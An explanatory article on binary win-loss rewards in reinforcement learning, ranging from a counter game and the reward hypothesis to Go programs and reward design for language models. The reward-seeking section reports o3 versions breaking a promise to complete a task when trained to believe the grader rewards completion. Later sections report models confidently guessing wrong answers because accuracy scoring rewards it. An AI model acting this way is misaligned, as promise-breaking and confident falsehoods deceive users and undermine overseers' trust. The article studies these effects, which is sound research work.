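# Binary win-loss rewards in reinforcement learning: how they are defined, how they train a system, and where they fall short

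## What a reward function is, and what a win-loss reward is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number called the *reward* that rates the result, and changes so that higher rewards become more likely. The rule that produces the reward is the *reward function*. In supervised learning, by contrast, the program imitates examples labelled with the right answer.

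The simplest reward function has two values, one for success and one for failure. Programs that learned from wins and losses alone play chess and Go better than any human, and developers now use the same signal to train language models on mathematics, code and computer tasks. This reward is useful because people can often recognise a win without knowing how to get one. However, a single yes or no at the end of a long attempt gives little information about which choices mattered.

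### A game with five counters

Five counters lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two of them, and whoever takes the last counter wins, so there are no draws. The learner, or *agent*, moves first. For now, its opponent plays at random, taking one or two counters with equal probability, or one if only one is left. The opponent could also be a copy of the agent, which is called self-play.

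The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose, here the number of counters left on its turn. The *action* is taking one or two. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing, written π(a | s), which is the probability of taking action a in state s. An untrained agent might take one or two with equal probability. The best policy beats every opponent by taking two at the start, which leaves three, and then taking whatever the opponent leaves. One complete game is an *attempt*, often called an episode or a rollout in the literature.

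In its standard form, a reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. *FlashRFCL* (2026), a paper on learning in simulation, uses the win-loss version, in which the reward is 1 if the action leads to a success state and 0 otherwise. In the counter game, the agent wins exactly when it takes all the remaining counters, so R(s, a) = 1 when a = s and 0 for every other move, including the strong opening move.

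The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Often the designer adds a *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the agent takes two, the opponent takes one, and the agent takes the last two. The agent's rewards are 0 and then 1. Its return is 1 without a discount, and 0.9 with γ = 0.9. If the agent had needed three moves to win, the discounted return would have been 0.81.

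Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. It also favours early rewards, and that can change which policy is best. With γ = 0.9, a guaranteed win on the tenth move is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39, while a 50% chance of winning on the first move is worth 0.5. If only winning matters, γ should be 1. That is also the usual choice for language models, according to Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on training them from human feedback.

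### From single moves to whole attempts

For games and exam questions, attaching the reward to the result is more natural. Here τ stands for everything that happened in an attempt, and R(τ) is the reward for its outcome. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the language-model case using a checker that takes a question and an answer and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

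This is a special case of R(s, a) in which the reward is 0 on every step except the last, where it is R(τ). Without a discount, the return is 0 + 0 + … + R(τ), which equals R(τ).

This construction works only if the final state and action contain enough information to determine the result, as they do in the counter game. If the rules also voided any game longer than three moves, counting both players' moves, the number of counters would no longer be enough, because taking the last counter would win on the third move but earn nothing on the fifth. The designer would have to add a move count to the state. If the agent lost a point for losing a game, the reward would have to depend on the opponent's reply as well as the agent's own move.

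Language models meet the condition automatically. A model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and the state is the question plus everything written so far. The last state and the last token therefore contain the whole answer. Lambert describes another convention, common in practice, that treats the complete response as one action. The attempt then has a single step, and the two forms of the reward function are the same.

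### Expected reward is the success rate

Let p be the *success rate*, the probability that the current policy wins. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and no discount, the expected return is

E[R] = 1 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = p.

When a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, an average reward of 0.56 over many games means that the agent won 56% of them, so raising the average means winning more often.

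One can calculate p for the counter game by hand, working backward from the end. With three counters left, the untrained agent takes two half the time, and the opponent wins by taking the last one. The other half of the time, the agent takes one, leaving two, and the opponent then has an even chance of leaving the last counter for the agent. The agent therefore wins with probability ½ · ½ = ¼. The same reasoning gives the values in the other rows.

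| Counters left on the agent's turn | Chance of winning, untrained policy | Chance of winning, best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 5/8 | 1 |
| 5 | 9/16 | 1 |

Each column is a *value function*, which gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Nobody can fill in such a table for chess, so a chess agent learns an estimate instead. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "value function" usually means this kind of estimate.

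When there are many tasks, the quantity to maximise is the success rate averaged over them, as Lin and colleagues derive for language models. Going from 10% to 20% on a hard problem then counts as much as going from 80% to 90% on an easy one. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that the plainest form of REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient method (a way of adjusting the policy directly from sampled results), maximises average p. GRPO, a popular algorithm for language models, instead comes close to maximising the average of arcsin √p, which gives extra weight to gains near 0 and near 1. The two objectives have the same optimum on a single question, because both rise with p, but they can make different trade-offs across many questions. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to plain p.

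A win-loss reward favors always giving the most likely answer, even when the outcome is uncertain. If it rains on 60 days in 100 and nothing distinguishes the days in advance, a forecaster who always answers "rain" receives an average reward of 0.6. One who answers "rain" at random on 60% of days averages 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses among options, makes the general point that expected 0/1 reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so this reward trains the model's answer but not its stated confidence.

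Discounting breaks the identity between the expected return and the probability of success, p. Rewarding success more than once also breaks it. If the attempt continues after the agent reaches a success state, and each further step there earns another 1, the return measures how long the agent stayed. Using values other than 1 and 0 matters less, because the expected reward is still a linear function of p.

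### Binary or graded, sparse or dense

A *binary* reward has two possible values, and a *graded* reward has more. A *sparse* reward is zero almost everywhere and typically comes only at the end of an attempt, whereas a *dense* reward gives feedback along the way. All four combinations exist, but people often confuse the two distinctions because win-loss rewards are both binary and sparse.

| | Sparse | Dense |
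|---|---|---|
| **Binary** | 1 for taking the last counter, 0 for everything else | 1 for every step on which a thermostat keeps the room within two degrees of its target, 0 for every other step |
| **Graded** | The share of tests that a finished program passes | The distance a walking robot moves forward on each step |

In Lambert's thermostat example, the return is the number of steps spent at the right temperature, so a dense binary reward does not give a win-loss result for the attempt.

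Sparseness and coarseness cause separate problems. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that when rewards are sparse, every failed attempt has the same total, so the agent has no guidance until it first succeeds, and then it still has to work out which steps deserved the credit. Coarseness is a problem even when each attempt is a single step. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that a binary reward is too coarse for cases such as a response that meets four requirements out of five. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, traces its most frequently repeated failure to binary rewards and advises making the reward continuous wherever possible. That requires a sound measure of partial success. A test suite provides a rough one, but it is much less clear what should count as half a win in the counter game.

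### Where the reward comes from

In a game, the rules determine who won. In mathematics and programming, a *checker* can compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. Training language models on such results is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Kyars's *What is RLVR?* also applies the term to formal proofs, tool use and other tasks with checkable outcomes. When only people can judge a response, developers usually train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate it, and use the predicted rating as the reward.

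### Reward, value, wants and goals

Two moves can earn the same reward but differ in value. With three counters left, taking one or taking two earns 0, but taking two loses for certain, while taking one and then playing well wins half the time. Values also change as the policy improves (from 1/4 to 1/2 in this state), while the reward function stays as the designer wrote it.

Nothing in the definition of reward requires the agent to want it. A trained counter-playing agent takes in a number of counters and outputs probabilities for its next move, so it plays exactly as before if the reward is switched off after training. Turner (2022) built a general argument on this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that those need not have been about reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking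 via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

Whether a particular system comes to pursue its reward is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence on language models has shifted. Højmark and colleagues took two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents describing a grader that rewards either finishing the task or honesty. Then they gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise. The later version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

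The experiment makes it hard to assume that a model trained on rewards will ignore where they come from. It does not refute Turner, who argued mainly that such agents would not come to value reward for its own sake, and who had not yet analysed models that already know a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. The experiment cannot show whether the model values reward for itself or pursues it as a means to something else.

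The designer's goal also differs from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) distinguishes whether the reasoning is correct from whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends only on the answer, so a response with nonsensical reasoning still earns 1 if it reaches the correct answer by luck.

Designers can also go wrong by rewarding too many things. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. Suppose the designer of the counter game believes that taking counters leads to winning, and so gives one point for each counter taken. In a game that starts with three counters, taking two earns two points but always loses. Taking one earns one point and gives an even chance of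 earning a second and winning, for an average of 1.5 points, so the reward favors the move that always loses. Rewarding only the last counter removes this problem, provided that winning is all the designer cares about and that a goal can be written as a sum of rewards. The second assumption is known as the reward hypothesis.

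## Deciding whether the goal fits in a single number

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. Under this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Anyone who sets up a win-loss reward assumes this, and also assumes that the number needs only two values.

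*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that a reward, such as 7, has no meaning on its own. Testing the reward hypothesis therefore requires describing goals without using rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues describe goals using preferences.

### Goals as preferences

A *history* is a sequence of observations and actions. Because chance plays a part, a policy leads to a lottery over possible histories. In the counter game, the untrained policy's lottery has a 9/16 chance of a history that ends in a win. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of lotteries. They consider one policy at least as good as another if its lottery ranks at least as high at every history length beyond some point.

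A sum of rewards can reproduce the ranking when the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four of them come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

*Completeness* requires the designer to prefer one of any two lotteries or judge them equally good. Suppose the designer of a sentencing assistant cares about justice and mercy and cannot rank a strict outcome against a lenient one. If the designer thought the two were equally good, they would prefer a slightly more just version of the strict outcome to the lenient one. If they don't, they cannot compare the two outcomes, and the goal violates the axiom.

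*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out cycles. A taxi company can violate it by preferring whichever of two routes is better on at least two of time, comfort and cost. Suppose the routes rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on time, C, A, B on comfort, and B, C, A on cost. Then the company prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

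*Independence* means that mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves the preference between them unchanged. Bowling and colleagues give a constrained goal that violates it. Applied to the taxi company, the goal is the highest average speed score with an average safety score of at least zero. Plan A scores 0.5 on speed and 0 on safety. Plan B scores 1 on speed and −1 on safety, which violates the limit, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and a very cautious plan C, which scores 0 on speed and 1 on safety. Mixing A with C averages 0.25 on speed and 0.5 on safety, while mixing B with C averages 0.5 on speed and 0 on safety. Both mixtures meet the limit and the one with B is faster, so the company now prefers the mixture with B.

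*Continuity* says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be an ambulance arriving in five minutes, B the same ambulance arriving in six, and C the ambulance killing a pedestrian. A designer who would accept no risk of a death, however small, to save a minute breaks the axiom. (The usual reply is that people accept such risks whenever they send out an ambulance.)

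If the ranking satisfies these four axioms, there is a *utility* u, a number for each history, whose expected value orders all the lotteries correctly. But a reinforcement learning agent collects its reward step by step, and nothing so far guarantees that u splits into steps. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, does. Put the same step t in front of both A and B. The strength of the preference between them may then shrink, but only by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on the step alone:

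u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

For example, if γ(t) = 1 and a fair coin decides which of two histories happens, the designer does not care which one has the extra step added at its start.

The counter game violates this axiom under the rule that voids any game longer than three moves. Adding a round at the start leaves a one-move win as a win but makes a three-move win void. If a void game is worth the same as a loss, the opening step would need γ = 1 when comparing the one-move win with a loss, but γ = 0 when comparing the three-move win with a loss.

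The main theorem now takes one line. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

and applying it repeatedly turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove the converse too. All five axioms hold exactly when some reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents the preferences. The varying discount lets the theorem cover games, since γ can be 1 during play and 0 once the game is over. The ordinary win-loss goal in the counter game passes all five tests.

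### Goals that no step-by-step reward expresses

A reward that depends only on the latest step is called a *Markov* reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express (*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, 2021). One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going up satisfies the task, and so does always going left, but no Markov reward ranks the four policies that keep to one direction above every other policy.

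A smaller example of theirs shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right button. It has to press left in one room and right in the other, but it can choose which room gets which. Let a(L) and a(R) be the total reward for always pressing left or right in the first room, and b(L) and b(R) the same for the second.

- The acceptable policies earn a(L) + b(R) and a(R) + b(L).
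- The unacceptable policies earn a(L) + b(L) and a(R) + b(R).

The two acceptable policies' scores add up to the same total as the two unacceptable policies' scores, so the unacceptable policies cannot both score below the acceptable ones. The designer can fix this by adding the last button pressed to the state and rewarding the system for pressing the other button.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the policies within a set became less alike. The exact shares matter little, because random sets of policies are a poor guide to what designers want.

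The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment and the freedom to use any real number as a reward. When the reward has to come from a finite set of values, the paper's version of the problem is NP-hard, so it has no efficient general solution unless P = NP.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argued directly against the hypothesis, using three familiar kinds of goal. Their fuller paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. A weaker test would require the reward only to make one chosen policy optimal, and some Markov reward can do that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state. They prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the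 ranking of imperfect ones matters.

Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal has several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce only a weighted sum of them. Suppose a developer wants a language model's weaker subject to be as strong as possible. Model X solves 90% of mathematics problems and 50% of coding problems, model Y solves 50% and 90%, and model Z solves 60% of each, so Z best meets the goal. If mathematics has weight w and coding 1 − w, Z beats X only when w is below 1/4 and beats Y only when w is above 3/4, so no weighting ranks Z first.

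Risk-averse goals fail to fit in a single number for a different reason. A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total return. Skalse and Abate show that no other Markov reward can have a return equal to this transformed total, provided that γ is at least 0.5 and we consider every conceivable sequence of steps. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward doesn't take those earlier earnings into account.

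They call the third kind *modal* because it concerns what could happen. "Always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back, whether or not it ever returns. In any single known environment, an ordinary reward can express this goal, for instance by penalizing every state with no way back. But the designer has to work out which states those are, and the list will be wrong in the next environment.

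The two papers' results are compatible, even though one title describes the hypothesis as false and the other describes it as settled. According to Bowling and colleagues, constrained goals violate independence or continuity, and their example of a risk-averse goal violates the fifth axiom. Researchers still dispute whether a goal that breaks an axiom is confused or is a good goal that rewards cannot capture.

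Bowling and colleagues defend independence with an argument from hindsight. After the coin lands heads, the taxi company's choice between plans A and B still depends on what would have happened had it landed tails, which they find hard to defend. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) disagrees in the case of living things, arguing that biological drives often work as minimum requirements, which no expected sum of a single reward can represent. The hindsight argument also seems weak when a law limits an average. If a regulator caps a fleet's accident rate, the risks taken on other trips affect how much risk this trip may add.

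### Rewarding the whole history

Some of these problems go away if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Given only the first four axioms, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When the rewards from an attempt are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history. This works for the two rooms, the constant direction and the three-move rule. It also works for aversion to risk in the total return, because the designer can apply the logarithm to the total before giving it as the reward. It does not work for the taxi company's constraint or the weaker-subject goal, which depend on averages over many histories. It also fails for modal goals in an unknown environment, because a record of what happened does not show what was possible.

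Including the full history in the state takes a lot of memory. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 10²⁰ histories of length twenty, and an agent that treats each as a separate situation will almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to study Markov rewards. Adding only the fact that matters to the state, such as a move count, usually takes less memory.

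A language model's state already contains the whole text, so the difficulty appears in learning instead. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a designer who combines two objectives through a threshold. The total for one objective may rise above the threshold and later fall below it, so the designer can't compute the combined reward until the attempt is over. The agent therefore gets zero on every earlier step, which makes the reward sparse even though the goal is naturally dense.

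### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

The reward hypothesis is that rewards can express any goal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further, proposing that pursuing a single reward in a rich enough environment can produce intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. The paper's main example from AI is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames together, whereas earlier researchers had treated them as separate problems.

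Vamplew and colleagues object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. They want the agent to receive a list of numbers, one per objective, and a function that measures how much the user values each combination. With a weighted sum, no choice of weights can reach some compromises between objectives, and an agent trained only on the combined number has to learn again when people's priorities change. They also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues illustrate their idea with an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects and might end up founding a corporation to collect them. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paper clips.

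Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that a method for the general problem will also solve the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a list of rewards is the general case, because a single reward is a list of length one. They also recall Sutton saying in 2015 that there is "no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They concede that their approach takes more computation and has been studied far less.

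The theorems support the critics on what a single number can express. A Markov reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum, and aversion to risk generally requires a reward for the whole history. But the central claim of *Reward is enough* is about the abilities that result from pursuing one reward, whichever it is, and the theorems don't address that. An agent could become extremely capable by collecting pebbles and still be a disaster, so both papers could be right. An agent given a list of rewards must still turn it into one ranking before it acts, though the user can change the ranking without retraining the agent from scratch.

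Interconnects' *Reward is not enough* raises a more practical objection. It argues that a number capturing one person's aims may exist but that people are unlikely to find it, and that it is harder still for a system to weigh one person's aims against another's. Board games avoid both problems because the players agree on the goal before they start.

### What a two-level utility leaves out

Even if the goal fits in a single number, using a win-loss reward also means giving all wins one utility and all losses another. In Go, the player with more points wins, and a half-point bonus for one side rules out ties. The table compares three options under each of three rewards: the win-loss reward, the same reward with a bonus of 0.02 for a crushing win, and the final score.

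| Option | Win-loss reward | With a 0.02 bonus | Score in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain win by half a point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Certain win by 50 points | 1 | 1.02 | 50 |
| 95% chance of a win by 50 points, 5% chance of a loss by half a point | 0.95 | 0.969 | 47.475 |

The win-loss reward values the two certain wins equally and the gamble less. If the reward is the score, the gamble is worth almost a hundred times as much as the narrow win. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) explains that rewarding the score produces weaker players because a small chance of an enormous win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

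The small bonus gives the order most players would want here, but it does more than break ties. If the gamble's chance of winning rises to 99%, its value becomes 0.99 · 1.02, or about 1.01, which is higher than the value of the certain narrow win. A designer who wants the margin to matter only between equally likely wins has a goal that violates continuity, and no bonus can express it exactly.

Go programs trained on wins and losses behave much as the table predicts. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis explaining afterwards that the program maximises its probability of winning, not its margin.

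*Challenge Match*, Fan's commentary on AlphaGo's 2016 match with Lee Sedol, follows such choices move by move, using the program's own estimates of its chances of winning. In the fifth game, AlphaGo's estimate was 84% after move 90. When Lee moved to reduce the territory in the centre, AlphaGo did not defend it, and soon afterwards played a solid, unambitious move. A few moves later, its estimate was 86%. Earlier in the game, it had let a whole group of stones die while its estimate barely changed. Fan calls this choice foolish by human standards, although the dead stones later proved useful.

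*SAI* (2019), a follow-up to the work by Morandin and colleagues, measured the habit. Two strong amateurs looked for suboptimal moves in 40 anonymised wins, half by Leela Zero, an open-source program trained on wins and losses, and half by a version of SAI that aimed for high scores. They found none in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 games and in 18 of SAI's 20. Leela Zero nonetheless won more often. The sample is small, and "suboptimal" here reflects a human sense of good play, which includes protecting the margin, something Leela Zero was not trained to do. A later program, KataGo, uses the score as a secondary target, according to *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022).

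A win-loss reward encourages a program to give up points when that makes a win safer, but neither encourages nor discourages giving them up when the result is not at stake. The second case is easiest to see in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes a position where an AlphaZero program rated every available move above 0.99 and preferred one that did not finish the game soonest.

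The reverse happens in losing positions. If a loss by one point and a loss by sixty are both worth 0, a 2% chance of winning justifies sacrificing any number of points. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes how AlphaGo, in the game Lee won in 2016, began making threats that lost points and that Lee could easily refute. The reward explains why the program would give up points, but not why it chose threats so unlikely to work.

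Some oddities of this kind have causes other than the reward. In a chess position discussed in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero played straight into a draw, while a grandmaster pointed to other moves that carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to make a mistake. Against a fallible opponent, those moves have a higher expected reward even when only the result counts, but AlphaZero's estimate left out the opponent's likely mistakes.

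In a game, players can ignore the margin of victory or defeat. In other tasks, people may care most about the difference between one failure and another. For example, one policy for a surgical robot might succeed in 96% of operations and kill the patient in the other 4%, while a second succeeds in 95% and stops safely in the other 5%, leaving the patient unharmed. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure favours the first policy, and so does any other pair of values in which success is worth more. To favour the second, the designer needs a third value for stopping safely.

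## Choosing the values for a win, a loss, a draw and no answer

When every attempt either succeeds or fails, the designer can choose almost any two numbers. Let a win earn w and a loss earn l, where w is the larger. If every attempt receives one of these rewards and there is no discount, the expected reward is

E[R] = w · p + l · (1 − p) = l + (w − l) · p

The expected reward rises with the success rate p as long as the reward for a win, w, is greater than the reward for a loss, l. Policies therefore rank in the same order whether the two values are 1 and 0, +1 and −1, or 100 and 99. In the simplest algorithms, a larger gap between w and l makes each update larger. The designer can offset this by reducing the step size, and group-based updates often cancel it automatically.

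The numbers start to matter when the designer adds a discount, lets some attempts end without a reward, or allows a third outcome.

### Discounts, draws and timeouts

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a loss earns −1. A loss 50 steps from now has a discounted value of −0.99⁵⁰, or about −0.605, while a loss 200 steps from now has a discounted value of −0.99²⁰⁰, or about −0.134. An agent that expects to lose therefore gains by stalling. If a loss earns 0, stalling gains nothing because the discounted value is 0 whenever the loss comes.

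The −1 can make an agent give up a chance of winning. Suppose it can attack, which ends the game in 50 steps with a win probability of p, or defend, which loses for certain after 200 steps. Attacking is worth 0.605 · (2p − 1), which is better than the −0.134 for defending only if p is above about 0.39. If attacking has a 35% chance of winning, the agent does better by defending. With rewards of 1 and 0, attacking is better whenever p is above zero.

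The same thing happens with draws. Without a discount, only the draw's relative position matters. If a draw earns d, the agent should prefer a certain draw to a gamble between winning and losing whenever its chance of winning is below

(d − l) / (w − l)

Chess players count a draw as half a win, which gives a threshold of 1/2 whether a win, a draw and a loss are worth +1, 0 and −1 or 1, ½ and 0. Football leagues that award three points for a win and one for a draw lower the threshold to 1/3. If a draw earns the same as a loss, the threshold is zero, and the agent will give up a draw for any chance of winning, however small.

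With γ = 0.99, the two chess scales no longer agree.

| Result | +1, 0, −1 scale, after 50 steps | +1, 0, −1 scale, after 200 steps | 1, ½, 0 scale, after 50 steps | 1, ½, 0 scale, after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.605 | 0.134 | 0.605 | 0.134 |
| Draw | 0 | 0 | 0.303 | 0.067 |
| Loss | −0.605 | −0.134 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor γ below 1, an agent that receives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss can prefer a draw in 50 steps to a certain win in 200. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, it prefers the win but stalls when it is losing. Setting γ to 1 removes both problems.

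Timeouts can cause stalling even without a discount. If a step limit stops an attempt before the final reward arrives, the agent gets 0. That is the same as a loss when a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, but the same as a draw when they are worth +1 and −1, so an agent that wins less than half the time then does better by stalling until the step limit. If the designer considers a timeout a failure, it should get the same reward as a loss. The state should also include the number of steps remaining, for the same reason it should include the move count in the counter game.

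### Letting a model say "I don't know"

For a language model answering questions, "I don't know" works like a draw. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer earn −L. If the model's best answer is correct with probability p, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answer only if p is above | Expected reward for answering at p = 0.6 | Expected reward for answering at p = 0.8 |
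|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The designer can get the same thresholds by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. With 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 75%.

The first row is the ordinary 0/1 reward. An answer with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing always earns more on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this for any beliefs the model might hold. They assume that each question has a correct answer among finitely many plausible ones, so at least one answer must have some chance of earning 1.

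### Does 0/1 scoring sustain confident errors?

Kalai and his co-authors use this result to explain why language models still confidently state falsehoods, or "hallucinate". They first made this argument in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

A model first learns to predict text, in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce such errors, but developers compare models mostly by accuracy, and a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the preprint, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

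On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring by accuracy discourages a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. On SimpleQA, the remedy lowered the accuracy of all four leading models tested. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question itself stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty. At L = 0, where abstaining makes no sense, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3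 and 9, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it does not show how many hallucinations those scores cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the preprint names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate their effects experimentally. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the incentive argument but adds that changing how a benchmark scores answers affects training only if the benchmark is also used as training data.

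*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a stronger objection, arguing that a language model cannot detect when an answer lacks a basis in fact. If so, rewarding abstention cannot help, because the model cannot tell when to abstain.

### Penalising wrong answers during training

Experiments with penalties count against that objection. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports training a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The experiments used the 1, 0, −L reward and varied only L, except for small changes to the settings when L = 0.

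With L = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With L at 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. This difference suggests that the model had some sense of its own uncertainty. It might only have learned to recognise hard puzzles, but that is enough to make abstention useful.

The same reward worked on competition mathematics with a larger model. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on a third of the problems.

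Stating the penalty in the prompt had much less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100, but the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but still too rarely.

A large penalty can also stop a model from answering at all, because early in training few of its answers are likely enough to be right to justify the risk. With L = 20, the puzzle model learned to abstain on everything. With L = 10, it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300.

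However, the reward formula doesn't reliably predict how often a trained model will abstain. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, so a model can earn the maximum by never answering. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual benchmark. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

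### When a penalty backfires

Chen and Li (2026) found in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* that penalising errors can also make a model solve fewer problems. They trained Qwen3-8B on 400 mathematics problems with a hard limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. One version received 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other received −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for failing to answer. They tested both on 500 new problems from the same collection, under the same limit.

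| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| The same, but −1 for wrong | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% |

The penalty nearly halved the wrong answers but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. Even when each error subtracted a point, the penalised model averaged a lower score, 0.192 per problem against 0.225 without the penalty. On a harder set of problems, the penalty reduced correct answers from 29.3% to 25.0% and wrong answers from 30.3% to 19.7%, so the average score rose.

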